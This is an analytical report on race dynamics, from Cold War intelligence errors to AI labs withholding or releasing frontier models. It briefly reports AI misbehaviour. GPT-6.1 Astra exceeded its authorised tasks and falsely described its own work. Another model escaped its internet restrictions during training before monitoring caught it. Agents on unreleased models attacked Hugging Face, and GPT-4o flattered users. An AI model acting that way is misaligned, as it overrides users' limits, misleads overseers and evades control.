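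In both models, states are at least as safe knowing nothing as knowing only their own strength. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. This finding doesn't extend to very hostile competitors with a capable laggard. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that everyone takes less care if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

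Players in a laboratory race seem to care a great deal about their position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development, and varied how dangerous the unsafe choice was. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A game can't reproduce the stakes of a real race, but the result makes it harder to assume that competitors who fall behind calmly give up.

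None of these models covers mistaken beliefs, because their players know the odds even when they lack information. Suppose instead that a leader with full enmity is 0.8 ahead of its only rival but believes the gap is 0.2. Under the rule for open races, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80% although the rival has done nothing. A leader that overestimates its lead is more careful and may lose the race. The United States made both kinds of error in the twelve years after 1949.

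### The Soviet bomb, August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan. The CIA had told President Truman in July 1948 that the most probable date was mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was remotely possible. Burr (2009) shows that the agency had made poor use of its intelligence. Its agents in Germany had learned about the production of distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates didn't take this into account.

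The Soviets didn't announce the test. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. By 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, was telling Truman that the likeliest explanation was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Yet a CIA paper of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman told the public on 23 September, saying in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949) that Americans were entitled to know of developments in atomic energy as far as national security allowed.

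Hillenkoetter assured Congress that the error was only a few months, which is fair counting from the earliest possible date, but it was nearly four years counting from the most probable one. The test greatly surprised the officials whose job was to foresee it. Its detection surprised Moscow, which hadn't known that the Americans could detect a test. Burr writes that the Soviets had wanted to keep the test secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work.

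Truman's announcement had the effect they feared. In October 1949 the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. He also asked for a review of American strategy, which produced NSC-68, an April 1950 report that called for a vast increase in military spending. Burr describes the Soviet test as one of several stimuli for the report. Truman held back the money until North Korea invaded the South that June. The Soviet bomb had probably made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion.

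The fear behind the decision to build the hydrogen bomb was justified, since Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1953. But American analysts who had just underestimated the Soviet Union now began to overestimate it. In October 1949 the Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the American Northwest, but even at the end of 1951 the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons.

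### Sputnik, October 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed about 180 pounds and sent out a radio beep. The rocket that carried it was more alarming, because a country that could launch a satellite might soon be able to hit an American city with a nuclear warhead.

President Eisenhower's government had expected the Soviets to launch a satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017) traces the warnings through the CIA's records. In December 1955 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it revised the date to 1957. In July 1957 a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. The analysts didn't know the day, and as late as 30 September a CIA report gave the impression that no launch was imminent.

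Much of this was public. The Soviets had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that began in July 1957. On the morning of the launch, the front page of *The New York Times* carried a Soviet scientist's account of his country's rocket work.

The United States could probably have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union. In 1955 Eisenhower's advisers chose Vanguard, a Navy project with an unfinished rocket, over an Army proposal that used an existing missile and would have been ready a year sooner. They preferred a scientific project that looked civilian and kept military technology out of sight, and they wanted to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries. Richard Bissell of the CIA had urged in 1954 that America seek the prestige of being first, and Eisenhower's aide Nelson Rockefeller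 warned that this was "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

President Eisenhower had expected the satellite but gave little weight to the shock it would cause. At a press conference on 9 October 1957 he said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Hardly anyone outside the government believed him. He did not explain that photographs from the secret U-2 spy plane had persuaded him that Soviet missiles weren't far ahead. In November he rejected advice from the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to reveal that America could photograph Soviet missile sites.

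Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Sputnik surprised American policymakers, but Ryan and Keeley deny this. Ryan and Keeley's account is better documented, although it appeared in the CIA's own journal and the agency has an interest in showing that it gave warning. The CIA was more modest in its 1958 review, pointing out that analysts had said the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957, not that they would.

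Within days of Sputnik's launch, Gallup reportedly questioned people in Washington and Chicago, and only about half of them called the satellite a serious blow to American prestige. Two cities can't represent the whole country, but the result suggests less alarm than the national panic that later accounts describe. Congress reacted more strongly. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, mocked the promise of a better American satellite by suggesting that it might have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers.

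The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, using the Army's rocket after a Vanguard had exploded on its launch pad. The institutions followed within a year of Sputnik:

- The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to run advanced military research.
- The National Defense Education Act, signed that September, paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.
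- NASA, the civilian space agency, opened on 1 October.

Much of this was already in place or proposed before Sputnik, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. NASA took over an aviation research body founded in 1915, and supporters of federal aid to education had been trying for years to get a bill through Congress. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that Sputnik and the Soviet missile tests led the US government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

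### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Many Americans then came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) faster than the United States. Bird and Bird define the missile gap as a comparison of planned American missiles with mistaken forecasts of Soviet ones.

Belief in a missile gap began with a real Soviet achievement, the first successful ICBM test in August 1957. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had asked Rowan Gaither for a study, and that November Gaither's panel warned that American bombers might be almost defenceless against Soviet missiles by 1959. It recommended spending tens of billions of dollars on missiles and fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the advice, but newspapers had reported the panel's conclusions by December.

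The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that stayed secret until 2011, records that a CIA paper in June 1959 accepted the claim as fact. That year the American defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

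Some evidence suggested that the Soviet missile program was moving slowly. A panel of experts advising Dulles had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by July 1959 but learned in August that there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were not in a hurry but still expected them to have as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Analysts based the forecasts on what one or two factories could produce. In February 1960 one of the analysts reported to Dulles that nobody had yet identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site.

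Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by US intelligence, 1959–60 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts had seen the Soviets continue testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that they meant to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was too cumbersome, and Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a better missile. Parkinson and Potter call this an error made on the strongest evidence available. That seems right, because a test programme looks much the same from outside whether or not its owner plans to deploy the missile widely.

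In January 1960 a new defence secretary denied that there was a missile gap, saying that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimates to get the answer it wanted. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection from inside the National Security Agency, describes how John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential campaign, when the press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of launchers and the United States with none.

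Photographs settled the question only once they covered enough ground. Suppose the forecast had been right and the Soviets had 160 launchers, in 20 complexes of eight scattered at random over the likely territory. American cameras covering a tenth of that territory would have had a 12% chance of missing every complex (0.9^20), so finding none would have been weak evidence against the forecast. Cameras covering half of it should have found about ten.

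The U-2 flights ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. A few months later, according to Gresham, the United States began flying Corona photographic satellites. By September 1961 analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. In June they had estimated 50 to 100 launchers. A memorandum of 6 September, since published by the State Department, gives the agencies' figures as ranging from "a few" to 125 and calls the June estimate "probably too high".

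The estimate of 21 September 1961 cut the number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) attributes the low figure to the Soviet decision to skip mass deployment of the first missile. It also describes a force the debate had mostly overlooked, some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Air Force dissented and put the number of ICBM launchers at about 50. Even the new estimate was more than twice the true number, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 was correct. The Air Force had forecast about 250.

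Belief in the missile gap faded soon after the evidence for it did, but its effects lasted. The United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961 against the Soviets' four, and over 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the false belief for this build-up and suggest that the Soviets might have prevented it by proving what they had. This is only partly convincing. Almost all of the American missiles entered service after the September estimate, so habit, contracts and the wish for a large margin of safety must have played a part. Proof would also have revealed how few missiles the Soviets had, which Khrushchev needed to hide. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the following year partly to make up the difference.

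### Three different mistakes

| | Soviet bomb | Sputnik | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What US officials expected | A test, probably in mid-1953 | A satellite, possibly in 1957 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| What happened | A test in August 1949 | A launch in October 1957 | 4 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Whom it misled | Officials and the public | Mostly the public | Officials and the public |
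| Was the rival's achievement real? | Yes | Yes | No, beyond the test flights |
| Time until outsiders knew the truth | 25 days | Hours | About four years |

Soviet secrecy hid how close the country was to an atomic bomb in 1949, and ten years later it hid how few long-range missiles the country had. Americans couldn't tell from the secrecy whether the Soviets were strong or weak, and having underestimated them once, they had reason to assume strength. American secrecy also did damage. Eisenhower wouldn't publish his evidence about Soviet missiles, so the public heard Khrushchev's boasts without it and Eisenhower seemed complacent.

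The race models fit these cases loosely. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the space race as an open contest between close rivals, and the ICBM race as a secret one in which the laggard believed itself far behind. Both were dangerous, as their model predicts. They also cite South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race, and countries that gave up on nuclear weapons because everyone knew they were far behind. But they chose these four cases to illustrate the model's four predictions, which is a weak test. The model also assumes that a race ends when somebody wins, and the missile race had no such end point.

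### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell sharply, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Obama had used the phrase in 2011 to argue for more research spending, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had applied it to China's reaction when a Google program beat the world's best Go players. People tend to use it when they want their own country to try harder.

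DeepSeek and Sputnik are most alike in how they surprised the public. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost a month before the panic, and the Soviets had announced their satellite plans two years before the launch, but only specialists were paying attention. Americans could also do more than people realised in both cases. The Army had a rocket that could reach orbit, and American AI companies could train models far more cheaply than outsiders supposed.

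The comparison with Sputnik fails on what the rival had achieved. Sputnik was the first satellite in orbit, whereas DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched a kind of model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 was more like the Soviet bomb, which copied an American achievement sooner than most people expected. Soviet spies saved their country's bomb project a year or two, by Burr's account, and DeepSeek may also have drawn on American work by training its models on OpenAI's outputs.

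Sputnik also demonstrated a weapon. Its rocket came from a state missile programme, so the launch had implications for Americans' physical safety. R1 came from a private company, and the immediate losses fell on shareholders. The Soviets kept their rocket to themselves, but anyone could download R1, test it and use its methods, so American companies could learn from it within days.

The fear that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 resembled the fear of a missile gap. In 1957 people saw a successful Soviet missile test and expected hundreds of missiles, and in 2025 they saw one cheap training run and concluded that frontier AI had become cheap. Both conclusions ignored the other costs involved. But unlike Khrushchev, who meant to deceive, DeepSeek stated plainly what its cost figure excluded.

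Sputnik led to the creation of agencies that still exist, whereas the most visible government responses to DeepSeek were device bans and a chip restriction that lasted three months. It is too early to compare the consequences fully, but the larger difference may be how quickly somebody corrected the record. Eisenhower kept his best evidence secret for the rest of his presidency, while Amodei put DeepSeek's training cost in context within days of the fall in Nvidia's share price.

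## Withholding models to avoid provoking a race

The Soviet Union hid its first atomic test partly to avoid spurring on the United States, and some AI developers have held back models for a similar reason. A public release shows rivals what is possible and how many people want it. Rivals then spend more and rush to catch up, cutting corners on safety. Withholding a model delays that reaction and gives safety researchers more time.

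The delay can't last longer than rivals allow. Suppose that a developer could release a model today, and that its closest rival will release a comparable one in m months. If the developer waits w months, then

delay to the race = the smaller of w and m

If a developer withholds a model for six months but a rival is only three months behind, the race starts only three months later than it would have. The other three months may be useful for testing the model, but they don't delay the race any further.

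### What a developer has to hide

Developers also withhold models to prevent misuse and to protect commercial secrets, and they often give several reasons at once. Each reason requires them to hide something different.

| Reason for withholding | What the developer must keep back | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a race | News of how good the model is | When a rival shows something similar |
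| Preventing misuse | Access to the model | When safeguards work, or a comparable model is freely available |
| Commercial secrecy | Methods, and outputs that a rival could train on | When rivals catch up |

Withholding a striking model may prevent misuse, but if the developer has announced it, rivals already know what to aim for.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the model's results on 14 February, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. Fear of a race wasn't among the reasons. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the model and hoped the delay would at first limit how many did.

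OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with versions of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

Other developers did show some restraint in what they released. By August 2019, no one had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists several developers that held models back or released them in steps, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. A student in Munich built a copy of GPT-2 and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish it. A group of students published theirs, partly to show that it could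 be done. Larger models came out between August and November, so OpenAI's restraint may have delayed public access to a model of that size by six to nine months. This is the best evidence that one developer's caution can spread, but it comes from a time when language models earned almost nothing.

The refusal also attracted a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", according to The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2 and attributed the discussion to this coverage. The discussion had declined by May. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model, but that can't show whether the delay helped, because smaller versions and replicas existed throughout.

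### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic's first Claude is the clearest case of a company withholding a model to avoid a race, and the only one here where the company also kept quiet about it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In the same passage, Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish work on making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo puts the end of training in the summer, perhaps because he counts later work on the model.

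Dario Amodei later gave two reasons for the delay, which he put at about six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled being unsure whether the model was safe and whether Anthropic wanted to start a race.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The race therefore began about three months later than it might have, which fits Amodei's estimate, reported by NDTV, that "probably the world gained a few months". The decision may have gained less time than that, because Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot from an unknown company might not have caused the frenzy that ChatGPT did. Google already had LaMDA and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so they would have learned little from Claude about what was possible, though they still lacked proof that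 the public wanted a chatbot.

Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by withholding Claude, and Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Waiting also let OpenAI set the terms of the race. Amodei and his co-founders had left that company because they felt its leaders weren't taking the dangers of AI seriously enough. He told Perrigo that withholding Claude was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

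OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 could provoke a race, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists this risk among the reasons for six months of safety work before the launch. OpenAI asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up its rivals, and they favoured a longer delay and a quieter launch. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT while it was still holding back GPT-4, and that launch set off the race even though it was quiet.

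### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the model's test results but gave access only to chosen partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it was concerned about misuse by hackers, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, largely without human help. The partners were to use it for defence.

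R&D World reports that the model led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks Anthropic listed. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, it scored 77.8%, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Anthropic also hadn't compared the model with the standard tools programmers use to find flaws.

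A shortage of computing power probably contributed to the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and its chatbot had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours offline. Anthropic was willing to use scarce computing power on its Glasswing partners, to whom it promised $100 million in credits, but serving the general public would have taken far more.

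The announcement didn't visibly slow other developers. Meta released its Muse Spark model the next day, though it must have planned that beforehand, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.8 points below Claude Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public in June. That gap equals about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. By this measure, Anthropic's lead had almost disappeared about two months after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Its lead in hacking may have lasted longer, since the index isn't designed to measure hacking ability.

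### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

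Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it gave up less readily on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would press on without permission. The decision was about the model's own behavior rather than misuse or commercial secrecy, and OpenAI didn't mention a race. Sam Altman had endorsed calls for a slower pace that month, but the company didn't present the shelving as an example of slowing down.

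The public lost less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). There is little sign that rivals held back, and METR's data from Anthropic show no slowdown through late October. OpenAI also kept developing models, and its November list of base models includes a GPT-6.2.

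### Stored jumps and secret leads

Withholding a model can combine two moderate jumps into one large one. By the earlier formula, if a company releases a model every six months and skips one, the next jump is eightfold instead of 2.8-fold. Amodei used a similar idea when he called the unreleased Claude a "one-time overhang". Rivals can shrink that jump by releasing their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Pro while Anthropic was holding back Mythos. The danger of a sudden jump is greatest when one developer is far ahead or when all the leading developers withhold models at once.

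Someone may also leak or steal the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A thief would have more reason to take a secret model that was far ahead of the public ones. Rivals may also react more sharply to discovering a large hidden lead than to a series of small releases, as Americans did when they learned of the Soviet bomb.

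A company that withholds its best model keeps the power that comes with it, because its own staff can use the model to write software, make discoveries or improve the next model while customers and governments work with something weaker. This mattered little in 2022 because Claude couldn't do much of Anthropic's research, but in 2026 holding back a release may calm rivals while the company uses the model to pull further ahead of them.

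Withholding a model also doesn't protect anyone from its behaviour inside the company. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models. On 20 September another OpenAI model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got round the restrictions on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

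Amodei argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that developers can test a model before release but can't truly know what it can do until they have deployed it to a million people. A developer that waits for proof of safety may therefore be waiting for evidence it can get only by releasing the model.

### Time for defenders

The strongest reply is that defenders who get a powerful model before attackers do can find and repair flaws first. Anthropic's partners had a nine-week lead between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and they kept an advantage after that because Anthropic added safeguards to the public model. The advantage lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, so it depends on rivals' releases as much as on Anthropic's.

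OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 shows how little such a delay can achieve. OpenAI used part of the time to build a detector, which caught about 95% of the text that the largest version wrote. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred was written by a machine, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 written by machines and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore be written by people. OpenAI thought the detector was too inaccurate to use alone.

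AI Futures Notes considers a permanent version of the strategy, in which developers always keep public models well behind internal ones so that defenders stay ahead. This would be expensive and take great discipline, and society might be unprepared for a later jump in public models. The essay adds that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a developer can train a public model to refuse dangerous biology questions without hampering defenders much. Preventing biological misuse may therefore not require withholding the whole model.

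Withholding a model also denies rivals a research tool and a model to copy. The essay calls this help to rivals plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models, but still favours release on balance. Developers can reduce the problem by blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do.

### Secrecy and agreements to slow down

Amodei compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both stayed silent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a less bleak game, because their two companies can observe each other and react. Each company chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the leading company's capability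 is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race at full speed, profits grow at α − β a year until a disaster happens. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g × (α − β), but without the risk. Both prefer the slower pace if

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

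where λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing. If racing would make profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, restraint pays once the risk exceeds 10% a year.

Shared restraint also lasts only if companies resist the temptation to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one company would do better by changing course. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

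They then suppose that a company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A company that secretly switches to full speed while its rival advances only as fast as safety does builds a lead of (1 − g) × the hidden period. If safety advances at half speed and capabilities stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. A longer hidden period makes cheating more tempting. In the theory, hidden capabilities bring neither profit nor risk until the company deploys them. Real companies can use hidden models to speed up their research, which makes cheating more attractive, but they also face danger sooner, which makes it less attractive.

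Secrecy can therefore help before a race starts but do harm afterwards. In 2022 Anthropic's silence may have kept rivals from speeding up. By September 2026, when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, the companies knew they were racing, and each needed evidence that the others would hold back. Publishing a model's test results without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, provides some of that evidence but also reveals what is possible.

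### The debate in late 2026

The employees' alarm that Axios reported in November turned an old question about single models into one about all future frontier models.

| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Keep frontier models inside the companies and sell narrower products | Some people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Stop training new frontier models | Other people in the same debate |
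| Hold back or slow down where necessary, and control internal use too | Anthropic |
| Adopt stricter requirements for releases and agree on industry-wide limits | OpenAI, with its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposing the limits |
| Release promptly unless development and internal use slow down as well | Eli Lifland, a forecaster who writes for AI Futures Notes |

Selling narrower products would address misuse and copying but do little to prevent a race. Each company would still know that its rivals had stronger models than the ones they sold, and could no longer judge those models from public releases. Business Today notes researchers' warnings that testing and using such systems internally is also risky. Stopping training would address that danger, but every leading developer would have to agree, and secrecy makes it harder to check that they have stopped.

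A promise to hold back also depends on the company's willingness to keep it. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that did. Its written position in 2023 was less strict, since it argued that safety research needs frontier models and that too much caution would leave careful developers behind.

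In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic saw no point in pausing alone while others caught up. On either reading, a company is most likely to abandon a promise to withhold its models when a rival is close behind, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

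## Releasing in small steps so that society can adapt

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 but later adopted nearly the opposite policy, iterative deployment, in which a developer releases successive models in small steps so that people can adjust to each one before the next arrives. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the change. The company once expected AI to go from solving toy problems to transforming the world in a single moment. If that were right, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can make the next system safer by learning from the current one.

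### From gradual release to limits on capability

OpenAI made the original case for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. The essay argues that a gradual transition gives people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI preferred getting quick feedback to planning without it.

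In the same text, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits, for example because releases empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. It also said developers might have to slow down at critical moments to give society time to adapt, even if they had solved the technical safety problems.

By June 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on that last point. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) still called wide access the safer path because it spreads power, but they also wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when safety work and society needed time to catch up.

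After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Altman admitted this wasn't a natural position for him. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal also goes beyond iterative deployment, which concerns how developers release models, not whether they may build the next one.

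### What the policy needs in order to work

Release exposes a model to far more situations than testing can. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. If testers hold 10,000 conversations, they have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If the public holds ten million, it will happen about ten times. The developer can learn from those cases and correct the next model, but by then about ten people will have received the advice.

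For small steps to help society adapt, four things have to be true:

- The public model is close to the best internal one.
- People notice each step and learn from it.
- Lessons from one model apply to the next.
- Institutions adjust faster than AI improves.

### The distance between public and internal models

In 2025 companies released most models soon after testing them, so the public models were probably close enough to the internal ones for gradual release to work reasonably well. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) still described an "immense" gap between how most people used AI and what it could do. It contrasted the popular idea of AI as chatbots and better search with systems that could beat the smartest people in difficult competitions. But some of that gap came from OpenAI's own choices, since it had probably not yet released the model behind its olympiad result.

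Public releases seem to track internal progress less closely in late 2026. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and employees at both leading companies describe far stronger internal models.

Product design can also hide a model that is already public. Buck and Anders point out that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, whose users can't be sure what the underlying model is doing. These products have higher margins, so the trend could continue even if release lags shrink.

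### What OpenAI learned from a flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began withdrawing the update.

OpenAI later explained that a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Afterwards it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. It also said it had learned how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

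This is a good example of learning from release. OpenAI could correct the fault quickly because it showed up in ordinary conversation, users complained loudly, and the model ran on the company's own servers, where it could restore the old version. None of this would help with a model that behaved well in conversation while concealing something worse, or with one whose weights anyone could download.

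The case also counts against relying on feedback from real use. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, and people with early access approved of it. A few expert testers gave the warning before the release, so a more cautious company could have learned the same lesson without exposing its customers.

### Do people notice small steps?

Small steps are easier to adapt to, but they are also easier to miss. OpenAI remarked in its 2025 text that daily life just kept going when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test. Governments have responded more readily to shocks such as DeepSeek's R1 than to larger measured gains. If that continues, a developer that avoids shocks by releasing in small steps may also remove the pressure to prepare.

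This is a serious problem for the policy, though it doesn't follow that sudden releases would be better. Many of the responses to shocks were hasty and short-lived, and specialists can learn from small steps that the public ignores.

### Do lessons carry over?

OpenAI cautions in its safety text that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones. The Hugging Face break-in supports that caution, since years of public releases had evidently not prepared OpenAI to prevent hundreds of agents from cooperating in an attack nobody had asked for. Releasing models in small steps offers only partial protection once their successors are dangerous inside the company.

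### How quickly institutions adjust

Schools were among the first institutions to deal with ChatGPT. New York City schools blocked it on their devices and networks in January 2023 and reversed the ban that May, after GPT-4 came out. Training teachers took longer. Surveys by RAND, a research institute, found that 23% of American school districts had trained teachers in AI by autumn 2023 and 48% a year later.

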